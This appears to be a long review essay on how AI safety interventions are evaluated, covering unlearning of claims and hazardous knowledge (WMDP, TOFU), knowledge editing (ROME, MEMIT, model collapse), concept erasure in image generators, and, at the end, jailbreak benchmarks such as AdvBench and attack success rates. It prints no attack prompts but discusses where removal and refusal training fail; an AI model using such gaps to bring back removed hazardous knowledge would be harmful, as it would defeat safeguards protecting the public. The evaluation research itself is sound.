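Unlearning on a good forget set should also remove knowledge that the set's questions don't cover. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested this with claims from research papers, including retracted ones. They wrote up to eight questions about each claim, kept those for which OLMo 3 7B's answers passed a check, and split them into two sets. If unlearning on one set removes the claim, the model should also fail the other set.

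It usually didn't. The table shows how many questions about computer science papers OLMo answered exactly right before and after unlearning with gradient difference (GradDiff above).

| | Question set 1 | Question set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.2% | 89.2% |
| After unlearning on set 1 | 55.6% | 87.1% |
| After unlearning on set 2 | 92.4% | 53.9% |

The kind of question used in the test therefore matters even when the target is a single claim. Some of the forgetting may be even shallower. In another run, the researchers unlearned set 1, and the model got 67% of that set's true-or-false questions wrong but none of those in set 2. The paper's sample claim has two such questions, one that states the claim correctly and one that misstates it. In every true-or-false example of successful forgetting that the paper prints, the model now calls a true statement false. If most of the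 correct statements were in set 1, the model could have produced this result by learning to answer "false" more often.

In some cases, unlearning one question set also affected answers on the other. Paul and colleagues used a version of NPO with retained data to remove medical claims from Llama 3 8B. After they unlearned set 1, exact answers on set 2 fell from 56.5% to 15.4%. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 64.8% to 47.3%. With claims from retracted papers, the same method again affected both sets and lowered the MMLU score by almost 14 points. The method seems to have removed the claims more thoroughly by damaging much of the model's other knowledge.

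Paul and colleagues also looked at which papers showed errors on both question sets after unlearning on only one. Whether errors spread to the second set depended more on the paper than on the algorithm, and the affected papers tended to have fewer citations. The researchers suggest that a little-cited paper is mentioned less in the training data, so unlearning one set of questions is enough to disturb what the model knows about it. This would fit the finding that rare facts are easier to remove.

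However, the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The analysis treats errors as signs of forgetting, but OLMo missed about 11% of the exact answers in set 2 before any unlearning, and only slightly more after unlearning on set 1. Many of the supposed spillovers may be questions that the model got wrong from the start. If it had learned little-cited papers less well, it would more often make errors on both sets for those papers, even without any spillover. Counting only errors that first appeared after unlearning would settle this.

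### Questions that touch both kinds of knowledge

In *Position*, a paper on the weaknesses of unlearning benchmarks, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) made small changes to the test questions. Each TOFU question covers one author, so they combined a question about an author the model should have forgotten and a question about one it should remember into a single prompt. A model that had never been trained on the first author invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly.

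The unlearned models mostly couldn't separate forgotten material from remembered material when asked about both together. One baseline from the TOFU paper trains the model to prefer a refusal over the forgotten answer. The resulting model scored well when asked only about remembered authors, but much worse on the paired questions, which it tended to refuse entirely. The same happened with ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten material and then corrupts them. Gradient ascent had a lower score on single questions, but did about as well on paired ones. A ranking based on single questions would miss this one advantage of gradient ascent.

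For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues took questions that a model should still answer correctly after unlearning and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget data. They excluded questions where it might have been a right answer. The change generally helped the original model, presumably because the new option was obviously wrong. After RMU, the same change lowered accuracy by 28% overall and by nearly 30% in college biology, leaving the model close to guessing. RMU seems to have taught the model to fail when it sees a certain term, rather than removing a body of knowledge.

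The choice of subjects used to test retained knowledge can hide damage, even with the original questions. In the WMDP results that Thaker and colleagues reproduce, RMU lowered the overall MMLU score by only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%. But computer security fell from 65% to 45%, and virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the score expected from guessing. Virology is very close to the knowledge RMU was meant to remove, so some loss there may be unavoidable or even desirable. Still, a developer who wants a model to help medical students would draw very different conclusions from the virology score than from the average.

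If a test cleanly separates what to forget from what to keep, a method can also succeed without unlearning anything. Every question and answer in TOFU contains the author's full name, so Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches for the names to be forgotten and replaces the response with a refusal when it finds one. It blocked at least 99.7% of the material to be forgotten and none of the rest. ECO's classifier relied on an even less useful shortcut in WMDP. The test software introduced questions to be retained with phrases such as "college biology", but never used the word "college" to introduce a hazardous question. Without these introductions, the classifier did worse than a coin toss, with an accuracy of only 37%.

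Several of the same researchers later built BLUR, a 2025 benchmark whose standard test combines forget and retain questions. Existing methods did much worse on it, and simple methods did better on average than newer ones. CleanSlate instead checks whether the model can still recite other songs and answer factual questions about the songs it should no longer recite. Paul and colleagues test background facts from the same papers as the forgotten claims. These facts survived in the OLMo runs that applied gradient difference to all the model's weights. However, gradient difference trains on retained questions as well as forgotten ones, so this may show only that it protects the questions it is given.

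### Do the usual tests include the hard cases?

Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate questions for what the model should forget and what it should keep. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers, and the five most common forget sets accounted for almost half of all evaluations. The table compares five well-known benchmarks on the properties that seem to make knowledge hard to remove.

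| Benchmark | How the model learns the target | How common the target is | Nearest knowledge it should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Fine-tuning | About the same for every author | Other invented authors |
| MUSE | Fine-tuning | Not varied | Other BBC articles, a Harry Potter fan wiki |
| *Who's Harry Potter?* | Pre-training | Very common | General language tests |
| WMDP | Pre-training | Unknown for most models | College biology, virology and computer security |
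| RWKU | Pre-training | Common, since the people are famous | Facts closely related to each person |

These benchmarks do include hard cases, most clearly in RWKU. Thaker and colleagues note that RWKU's baseline methods can't forget the targets while keeping the related facts. But none of the five benchmarks deliberately varies how common its targets are, so a paper that uses only one can't show how its results depend on frequency. Using several doesn't easily solve this, because the benchmarks differ in many other ways.

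None of the five clearly includes the case that TOFU was meant to represent, a private person whom the model encountered a few times in pre-training. The evidence doesn't show whether TOFU makes knowledge of such a person look easier or harder to remove than it is. It should be easier to remove than knowledge of a celebrity because the person appears rarely, but removing it could do more damage than removing an invented author because the model learned it in pre-training. Krishnan and colleagues come closest with their rare facts in OLMo, whose public training data let anyone count how often a name appears. Researchers could use the same counts to choose real people who appear only a few times and compare them with invented people whom the model has seen equally often.

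## Does knowledge editing succeed equally on all facts?

Papers on knowledge editing often test thousands of facts, far more targets than papers on steering or unlearning. They usually report an average success rate, which can be close to 100% even if a method does badly on well-known subjects or occasionally ruins the whole model.

### What counts as a successful edit?

Researchers usually report three scores. Suppose an edit changes Lyon's twin city from Beirut to Manila. Efficacy is the share of edits that succeed on the original prompt, such as "What is the twin city of Lyon? It is". The paraphrase score is the same share on reworded prompts. The neighborhood score measures how often the model still gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one for other subjects where the old answer is true, such as Cairo, whose twin city is also Beirut.

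On the CounterFact benchmark of false facts, all three scores compare two probabilities. For *N* edits with prompts *x*, original objects *o* and new objects *o\**, efficacy is

$$\text{ES} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[P(o_i^{*} \mid x_i) > P(o_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

An edit therefore counts as successful if the model gives Manila a probability of 2% and Beirut 1%, even if it would answer "Paris". The other common benchmark, zsRE, requires the model to produce the new answer. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) calls this a stricter criterion.

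In *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023) show that an edit can pass a comparison of probabilities even when the difference is very small. They edited the objects of facts in GPT-2 XL, a small older model, and then asked for the relation instead ("The relation between Lyon and Manila is"). ROME, a widely used method that rewrites one weight matrix to change one fact, succeeded on 96% of these prompts, but the average difference in probability was only 0.17 percentage points. Another method, Knowledge Neurons, changed only 30% of the objects but still scored 83% on the relations.

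The choice of benchmark can also determine whether a method seems to work. MEND uses a second network to turn an ordinary training step into a small edit. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2, Cheng and colleagues measured its efficacy at 71% on zsRE but 0.5% on CounterFact, even though CounterFact's criterion is weaker. In a separate run with 100 CounterFact edits, Llama 2 scored 20% before editing, so MEND seems to have done worse than no editing, unless the two runs used different scoring. The number of edits matters too, since Wei and colleagues report 94% for MEND on CounterFact in GPT-2 XL.

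### Are facts about well-known subjects harder to edit?

*On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024) groups CounterFact's edits by three measures of popularity. Frequency is the number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Connection is the number of links the subject has in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Co-occurrence is the number of two-step paths in Wikidata between the subject and the object. The paper then makes the edits with ROME and with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads many edits over several layers.

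Edits to popular facts succeeded less often, mainly on reworded prompts. On the original prompts, success stayed high, falling only slightly as popularity rose. The table shows how far each method's success on reworded prompts fell below its average for the most popular facts.

| Measure of popularity | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | about 14 points | about 11 points |
| Connection | about 21 points | about 13 points |
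| Co-occurrence | about 9 points | about 7 points |

ROME averaged 74.7% on reworded prompts in Llama 2 7B, so a 21-point gap would leave it at about 54% for the best-connected subjects. The benchmarks contain few such subjects. Most benchmark subjects get 100 to 1,000 page views a month, while subjects in two popular question-answering datasets more often get 10,000 to 100,000. A company correcting what its chatbot tells people about presidents and football clubs should therefore expect worse results than the benchmark average.

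Ma and colleagues suggest that models remember popular facts better and so resist changes to them more. This fits the finding that frequent facts are harder to unlearn. But the evidence linking popularity to memory is modest, with rank correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 within most types of relation. Even with worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 could recall only 57% of CounterFact's original facts, so for many of the benchmark's edits the model has little existing knowledge to overwrite.

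### Does it matter whether the model already knew the fact?

An edit can change a fact the model has learned or add one it hasn't learned. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark that includes both kinds. It has 2,000 facts more recent than the models' training data, plus false versions of 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects.

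Their main results don't show which kind of fact is easier to edit, because the scores cover only successful edits. That makes sense for studying an edit's consequences, but reading the results as overall success rates would be selecting on the outcome. The number of edits they kept is more useful for this comparison. Averaged over ROME, MEMIT and MEND, 40% to 49% of the recent facts were edited successfully in four open models, compared with 69% to 80% of the random facts and 72% to 83% of the popular ones.

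So injection seems harder than modification, though the comparison is imperfect. Some recent facts add another correct answer, such as a newly recorded sibling, so a model that names an older sibling may be right and still count as a failure. Many of the random facts are about obscure subjects, which the models may not have known either. The count also depends on whether the new object's name appears anywhere in the model's answer, and Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) found in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* that such matching tends to produce false positives.

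Edits to popular subjects do no worse than edits to random ones in these counts, which agrees with the high scores on original prompts in the popularity study. They do worse on other facts that should change as a result. If an edit gives someone a new mother, for example, the model should also give that person new siblings. With ROME on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, such logical consequences were correct 53.8% of the time for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on an edit to a popular subject.

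Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested edits with DocTER, a benchmark that supplies each new fact in a news-style document. Edits generally worked better when more sentences in the document mentioned both the subject and the new object. This is compatible with the finding about popular subjects, because repetition in the document strengthens the new fact, while popularity in the training data probably strengthens the old one.

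The frequency of the new answer may also affect whether an edit lasts. Cheng and colleagues noticed that when they trained edited models further on other tasks, edits to common answers such as "English" and "piano" tended to survive, while an edit to "Lecanorales", an order of fungi, did not. But they picked these examples by hand, and their short list of erased edits also includes the more common "Poland" and "Philadelphia".

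### The few edits that ruin a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found that a single ROME edit could leave a model unable to write coherent text. To find such cases, they applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of the model and measured the edited model's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. They counted a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse, whereas the unedited models scored between about 37 and 68.

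ROME caused collapse with 77 edits in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B. Many edits broke more than one model, so only 107 were distinct. The worst one reduced GPT-J's accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, from 75% to 52%, about chance level.

These cases are rare, but their subjects aren't obscure. In both GPT models, nearly all the subjects were single common words at the start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". In Llama 2, they were usually names ending in a period, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr."

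CounterFact has 21,919 edits, and the 77 that broke GPT-2 XL are 0.35% of the total. Even if all 77 counted as complete failures, they would lower average efficacy by only about a third of a percentage point. A random sample of 120 edits would include none of them about two-thirds of the time. The usual check for collateral damage, which tests whether unrelated answers stay the same, doesn't reliably catch them either. One edit, which changed the maker of the software Motion from Apple to Microsoft, got a perfect score on this check even though it raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 6,275. Another edit scored zero but left the model's abilities almost intact.

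The same method can look disastrous when it is tested only on hard cases. Yang and colleagues used ROME to make 107 ordinary edits to Llama 2 one after another, and the model's perplexity stayed almost unchanged at 37.5. After the 107 hard edits, its perplexity was over 100 billion. MEMIT also kept Llama 2 much more stable on ordinary edits than on hard ones, while MEND and a form of fine-tuning ruined the model on both sets.

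They then asked GPT-3.5 to write more edits with common one-word subjects at the start of the prompt. Of the 1,392 different edits it wrote, 469 (34%) made GPT-2 XL collapse, almost a hundred times the rate in CounterFact. The features the hard cases shared are therefore good predictors of collapse. The 469 edits became a new test set, HardEdit, which is useful for stress tests. But because the team kept only edits that had already caused collapse, failure rates on HardEdit don't apply to ordinary edits.

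The cause was partly a bug. ROME treats a weight matrix *W* as a store that maps a key *k*, which represents the subject, to a value *v*, which leads to the object. To insert a new value *v*<sub>\*</sub>, it computes

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W\bar{k})(C^{-1}\bar{k})^{\top}}{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^{\top}\bar{k}}$$

Here *C* is a constant that summarizes the other keys, and the bar marks a key averaged over copies of the subject with different random texts in front. The original code also used a key without any text in front. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that this usually makes little difference, but that GPT models represent the first token of a prompt very differently from later ones. When the subject was that first token, the two keys no longer matched and the denominator came close to zero, which made the change to the weights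 enormous. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 in collapse cases and 9.60 in normal ones. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) independently found the same inconsistency and released new code.

Using the averaged key throughout prevented collapse, but the hard facts still didn't edit as well as normal ones. Efficacy on them was 5% in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama 2, compared with over 90% on normal facts. Putting random text in front of the test prompts raised efficacy to between 91% and 100%, but success on reworded prompts was still only 17% to 33%, compared with 42% to 50% for normal facts.

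### Is the problem the facts or the scoring?

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested editing under more realistic conditions and found an average success rate of 38.5% in Llama 2, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. They changed both the targets and the scoring. Their new benchmark, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, and they used only those a model got wrong before editing.

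The scoring they criticize is more generous than it looks because it gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer when testing each later word, cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, and gives credit for partial matches. Their realistic version adds instructions to the prompt, lets the model write until it stops, and has another model judge the answer.

All three benchmarks were scored both ways, so the effect of the scoring can be separated from the effect of the targets. The table starts with the older benchmarks under the usual scoring, then changes the scoring, then changes the targets to QAEdit. The figures are averages over Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the first two rows cover all the methods tested.

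| Methods and older benchmark | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring | QAEdit, realistic scoring | Drop due to scoring | Drop due to targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All methods, zsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% | 38.9% | 52 points | 5 points |
| All methods, CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% | 38.9% | 41 points | 17 points |
| ROME, zsRE | 90.6% | 72.3% | 61.0% | 18 points | 11 points |
| ROME, CounterFact | 98.7% | 86.0% | 61.0% | 13 points | 25 points |

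Averaged over all methods, most of the drop comes from scoring, as Yang and colleagues conclude. But their average includes GRACE, which stores edits in an added memory and scores below 4% on every benchmark under realistic scoring. When a method fails on every benchmark, the choice of targets can't make much difference. For ROME, which still works fairly well, the change from CounterFact to QAEdit accounts for about two-thirds of the drop. MEMIT's results are similar.

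The usual scoring hides the differences between targets because nearly every edit passes. The average over all methods is between 95% and 97% on each benchmark, so a researcher who changed the targets but not the scoring would have concluded that the choice of target made almost no difference.

The facts themselves may not account for all of the part due to targets. QAEdit's prompts are questions, while CounterFact's are unfinished sentences, and the answers may differ in length. QAEdit also leaves out questions that the model already answered correctly. Two of its three sources are the datasets in which Ma and colleagues found more popular subjects. That popularity could explain some of the difficulty, but testing this would require splitting QAEdit's results by popularity.

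### Have newer methods narrowed the gaps?

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compared older editing methods with two recent steering methods. SAKE (2025) steers the final layer, while their own MEGA steers a range of middle and late layers. They used 120 edits from CounterFact and 120 from the popular part of the ripple-effects benchmark. The table shows success on the original prompts.

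| Method | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, popular | Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | Llama 2 7B, popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| MEMIT | 81% | 55% | 100% | 98% |
| SAKE | 99% | 45% | 98% | 47% |
| MEGA | 99% | 80% | 99% | 82% |

On this basic measure, the newer methods have a wider gap than ROME, which dates from 2022. A paper that tested SAKE only on CounterFact would have missed a drop of over 50 points. Besides popularity, the two sets differ in how Cao and colleagues selected them. They took the first 120 CounterFact edits in their source file, but chose the popular edits to include enough questions about consequences. Still, the same change of targets barely lowered ROME's score.

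Newer methods did better on some of those consequences. Some questions identify the edited subject through a different one. For example, after an edit to the singer Prince's siblings, the model might be asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. MEGA answered 45% of these questions correctly in GPT-2 XL and 25% in Llama 2, compared with 0% and 4% for ROME. The overall ranking also depends on the target set. In Llama 2, MEGA's average across all scores was far higher than ROME's on CounterFact (0.95 against 0.63) but lower on popular subjects (0.42 against 0.50). Most of MEGA's lead on CounterFact comes from two tests in which the prompt casts doubt on the new fact.

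Other recent work suggests that the usual tests still overstate success. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reports that editing methods often score highly by making a model imitate the target answer without overwriting what it had learned. According to *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), single edits consistently make models more uncertain in ways existing benchmarks don't detect.

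### Thousands of facts, a few dozen relations

Large edit sets give knowledge editing studies an advantage over steering and unlearning studies, which test fewer targets. With thousands of edits, Ma and colleagues could compare groups of facts by popularity, and Yang and colleagues could find a failure that affects one edit in 300, or one in 1,000 in Llama 2. A study of 40 behaviors is too small for either analysis.

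But the facts cover only a few kinds of relation. The version of CounterFact that Wei and colleagues used has 21,919 edits built on 34 relations, such as a person's native language or a company's headquarters, an average of about 645 edits per relation. The ripple-effects benchmark has 54 relations. If success depends on the relation, treating every edit as an independent target can make the error bars too narrow.

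There are good reasons to expect editing to succeed more on some facts than on others. Cohen and colleagues point out that editing a model to place Rome in France should also change the Colosseum's country and the language people speak in Rome, while giving Prince another sibling affects far fewer facts. Relations also differ in whether a new object must replace the old one or can be added to it, as with siblings. But Wei and colleagues average their main results over all 34 relations, and Cohen and colleagues pool theirs over 54, so neither set of scores shows which relations are hard to edit. Both benchmarks label every edit with its relation, so researchers could report success by relation without running new experiments.

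## Are some visual concepts easier to remove from image generators?

Knowledge-editing researchers can test thousands of facts, but tests on image generators usually cover far fewer concepts, partly because each concept takes a long time to test. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) timed four removal methods in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, and three of them took about an hour on a high-end graphics processor to remove a single concept. Researchers then have to generate and check hundreds of images.

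### The usual targets

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes how researchers usually test the removal of unsafe content, objects and artistic styles. For unsafe content, they use I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that real users wrote. For objects, they write prompts such as "A photo of" followed by the object's name, and for styles, they use a shared list of prompts that name artists.

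Nudity is convenient to test because a free detector, NudeNet, finds exposed body parts automatically. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the original papers for most of the methods they compared tested no unsafe content other than nudity. The objects often come from Imagenette, ten easily recognized classes from the ImageNet photo collection, so a standard ImageNet classifier can check for them. Van Gogh's style is easy for people to recognize, but Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that no reliable detector for artistic styles exists. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text.

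Chen and colleagues left hateful and extremist images out of their comparison because these depend on context and often have no distinctive look. That is reasonable when a benchmark needs consistent labels, but it means the comparison doesn't test some of the concepts that could be hardest to remove.

### Cats, dogs and golf balls

In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) tested 11 methods of removing 18 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator from 2022. They drew three objects at random from CIFAR-10 (cat, dog and frog) and three from Imagenette (gas pump, golf ball and tench, a freshwater fish). They also chose four artists, four celebrities and four copyrighted characters or logos.

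Their first score uses prompts that name the removed concept. GPT-4o describes the pictures from the original and altered generators, and the score compares the two descriptions, *d* and *d′*:

$$M_1 = \lambda\cos(d, d')$$

The factor λ is zero if both GPT-4o's description and a second model's yes-or-no answer indicate that the concept is still there. When the concept was gone, the similarity was nearly always between 0.93 and 0.98, so the averages below roughly show the share of images from which it had disappeared. ESD trains the generator to steer away from a concept, while UCE uses a single calculation to rewrite the weights that connect words to images. SPM, MACE and Receler add small trainable parts, and Receler trains its parts against prompts designed to bring the concept back.

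| Concept | UCE | ESD | SPM | MACE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Dog | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Frog | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Tench | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Golf ball | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Van Gogh | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Pikachu | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Donald Trump | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

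Fuchi and Takagi conclude that most methods can remove proper nouns, while common nouns such as "cat" and "dog" can be difficult. The lowest score for any method on any of the 12 proper nouns was 0.78, which supports the first claim. But every method scored above 0.93 on the common nouns "tench", "gas pump" and "golf ball", so something other than the type of noun must explain why cats and dogs are harder to remove.

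Results also differed between the three difficult animals. UCE removed cats completely but left dogs in about four out of five images. Only two of the 11 methods removed dogs reliably, and one of them, SDD, badly damaged the generator's ability to draw anything else.

Nearly all the low scores are close to multiples of 0.1, which suggests that each is based on about ten images. Chance could therefore explain the gap between 0.39 and 0.58, but not the one between 0 and 0.97. The checking method may also make some concepts look easier to remove than they are. A general description of a picture will mention a cat, but it may call a tench a fish or a politician a man in a suit, and the removal then counts as a success even though the concept is still in the picture. Running the same check on the original generator's images would show how often this happens.

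A second score uses prompts that only hint at the concept, such as a description of a swirling starry night. On Van Gogh, nine of the 11 methods scored below 0.02, although all of them had scored about 0.94 or more when the prompt named him. Fuchi and Takagi describe SPM as good on proper nouns but poor on some objects. This fits the first score, where SPM did worst on dogs and frogs. When the prompts only hinted at the concept, however, SPM scored zero on three of the four painters and on all three difficult animals.

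### Why do other tests find almost complete removal?

Bui and colleagues compared their method with five earlier ones, including ESD, UCE and MACE, by removing five Imagenette classes at a time. They counted a removal as successful if the class wasn't among the ImageNet classifier's top five predictions. The lowest success rate was 88.9%, for ESD, which scored zero on cats, dogs and frogs in the other study.

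The two studies differ in their concepts, classifiers and prompts, but Fuchi and Takagi's scores help separate the effects of these differences. ESD still scored about 0.97 on the three Imagenette classes with their prompts and classifier, so changing those made little difference for Imagenette objects. Changing the concept had a much larger effect. The main uncertainty is whether their classifier recognizes a tench as reliably as a cat.

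Bui and colleagues introduce this experiment as a test on concepts such as "Dog" or "Cat", but Imagenette has neither class. Its only animals are the tench and the English springer, a breed of dog. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds and no class for dogs in general, so a generator that draws a poodle instead of a springer passes the test. A method has to remove every breed to remove "dog". Using the ready-made classifier therefore leads researchers to test narrow concepts, which are probably easier to remove.

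A method with a high removal rate can also damage the generator's ability to produce other concepts. UCE removed 100% of the unwanted classes, but the classifier's top guess was correct for only 23% of images of the classes UCE should have kept, compared with 78% for the original generator.

### Nudity, violence and horror

Chen and colleagues tested 13 methods, counting variants, on three kinds of unsafe content. A classifier counted the unsafe images before and after removal, and the score is the proportional reduction:

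$$\text{EP} = \frac{N_{\text{before}} - N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}}$$

The table gives results on the I2P prompts. SLD steers each image away from unsafe content during generation, without changing the generator's weights. AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder using prompts designed to bring back the removed content. SalUn retrains the weights that matter most for generating the unwanted images.

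| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, strongest setting | 97% | 99% | 90% |
| AdvUnlearn | 72% | 94% | 45% |
| SalUn | 81% | 76% | 36% |
| UCE | 65% | 65% | 5% |
| MACE | 65% | 57% | −14% |
| ESD-u (a variant of ESD) | 64% | 18% | 2% |

UCE, MACE and ESD-u remove nudity almost equally well, but none of them works on horror. After MACE was applied, the generator produced 14% more horror images than before. A paper that tested only nudity would have missed these failures, and Chen and colleagues list SalUn and MACE among the methods whose original papers did test only nudity.

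They suggest that horror is harder to remove because it depends on mood, atmosphere and symbolism, whereas nudity and violence involve concrete things such as body parts and blood. But they acknowledge that a method's settings may not suit every theme, and they used the settings recommended in the original papers. If the methods' developers chose those settings by testing on nudity, the poor results on horror could partly reflect that choice. Repeating the test with settings chosen separately for each theme would help distinguish the two explanations.

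The measured success of removal also depends on the kind of prompt used. When Chen and colleagues used MACE to remove all three themes together, unsafe images fell by 67% on prompts built from a fixed template but by only 10% on sentences from the message board 4chan. A fair comparison between themes therefore has to use the same kind of prompt for each.

### Does breadth make a concept harder to remove?

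Image generators of this kind start from random noise and repeatedly predict what to subtract from it, guided by the prompt. Many removal methods retrain this prediction, ε, so that the unwanted concept *e* leads to the same result as a replacement *r*, such as an empty prompt. A second term keeps the result for a neutral prompt *n* unchanged:

$$\min_{\theta'}\ \lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(r)\rVert^2 + \lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(n) - \epsilon_{\theta}(n)\rVert^2$$

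Here θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the new ones. The first term covers only the words that researchers supply. Many other words can also produce a broad concept, so the generator may still draw cats from "kitten" or "tabby" after retraining on "cat". If researchers add tigers to the second term to protect them, the two terms conflict wherever the generator draws cats and tigers in similar ways.

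Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment that bears on breadth. Using a simple method that tells the generator what to avoid, they removed one keyword and counted how many unsafe images disappeared for related keywords. Removing "nudity" eliminated an average of 85% across the four nudity keywords. Removing "violence" eliminated 74% across its five keywords, and removing "horror" only 57% across its five. Removing "horror" eliminated only 5% of the unsafe images for "human flesh", whereas removing "human flesh" eliminated all of them for "horror". A single word seems to cover less of horror than of nudity, as the explanation predicts, but judging by the percentages, there were only about 20 images per keyword.

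None of these experiments varies only the breadth of the concept. Cats and dogs are also much more common than tench in pictures and captions, and facts that appear often in training data are harder to remove from text models. Researchers could remove "dog" and "English springer" with the same method and score both removals with the same judge, then repeat this with pairs in which the broad and narrow concepts are about equally common in the training data.

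### Damage to similar and related concepts

Amara and colleagues built EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts, to measure how removing a concept affects its neighbors. They used a language model to generate many of the neighbors, such as tiger and lynx for cat. Each cell in the table gives the share of images in which CLIP recognized the removed concept, which should be low, and then the share for its neighbors, which should stay near the original level.

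| Relationship | Original | Receler | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar objects (cat, tiger) | 87% / 85% | 8% / 65% | 16% / 66% | 9% / 64% |
| Similar painters (Monet, Pissarro) | 72% / 69% | 9% / 23% | 20% / 49% | 15% / 27% |
| Same category (goldfish, guppy) | 83% / 92% | 4% / 37% | 14% / 67% | 7% / 60% |
| Linked pairs (sun, moon) | 88% / 89% | 10% / 58% | 11% / 71% | 9% / 65% |

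The methods removed painters nearly as well as objects, but removing a painter did more damage to similar painters than removing an object did to similar objects. A paper that tests removal on Van Gogh and checks for damage only with everyday scenes would miss the damage to similar painters. Fuchi and Takagi used such a check, with 1,000 ordinary captions, and nearly every method scored close to the maximum.

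In the closest thing to a test of overlap, Amara and colleagues removed "cat" while adding tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the list of concepts to preserve. This partly protected those animals, but cats gradually reappeared as the list grew. Preserving unrelated concepts, such as houses and boats, didn't prevent the damage to similar animals. These results support the idea that removing a concept conflicts with protecting similar ones, though the evidence is example images for a few concepts, not success rates across many.

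EraseBench also casts doubt on the idea that cats are inherently hard to remove. After ESD, CLIP recognized a cat in 14% of EraseBench images, whereas Fuchi and Takagi found that ESD removed no cats. UCE left cats in 47% of images on EraseBench but in none in the other study. Both studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4, but their prompts, judges and some of their settings differed. Seals were harder to remove on EraseBench. With three of the five methods, the share of images in which CLIP recognized a seal rose from 53% before attempted removal to between 67% and 74% after.

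Bui and colleagues measured damage across 25 ImageNet concepts and found that removing one concept mostly damaged closely related ones. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote, a small structure that holds church bells. The original generator drew these recognizably only about 60% of the time, and they got worse whichever concept was removed, even Taylor Swift. Amara and colleagues had dropped concepts that generators consistently struggled to draw, because it is hard to benchmark the loss of something a generator could barely draw. If the oboe and the bell cote are typical of such concepts, this also excluded some of the concepts most likely to be damaged when others are removed.

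## Does refusal training look better on some harms than on others?

The attack success rate, the usual score for refusal training, is an average over a list of harmful requests. Suppose hazard category *c* makes up a share *w* of the requests, and the model gives unsafe answers to a share *r* of those. The score is then

$$R = \sum_{c} w_c\, r_c$$

Training can change the *r* terms, but whoever wrote the list has already fixed the weights. A model that refuses to help with weapons but reproduces copyrighted lyrics looks safe on a list full of weapons requests and unsafe on a list full of requests for lyrics.

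### What the early lists contained

AdvBench, a popular list from 2023, consists of 520 requests that a language model wrote. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) points out that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions. *Intent Laundering* (2026) compared the requests in pairs and found that over 45% were near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a same-sized sample of math problems. AdvBench therefore tests far fewer than 520 distinct targets, and a model that learns to refuse a few common themes has each of them counted many times in its score.

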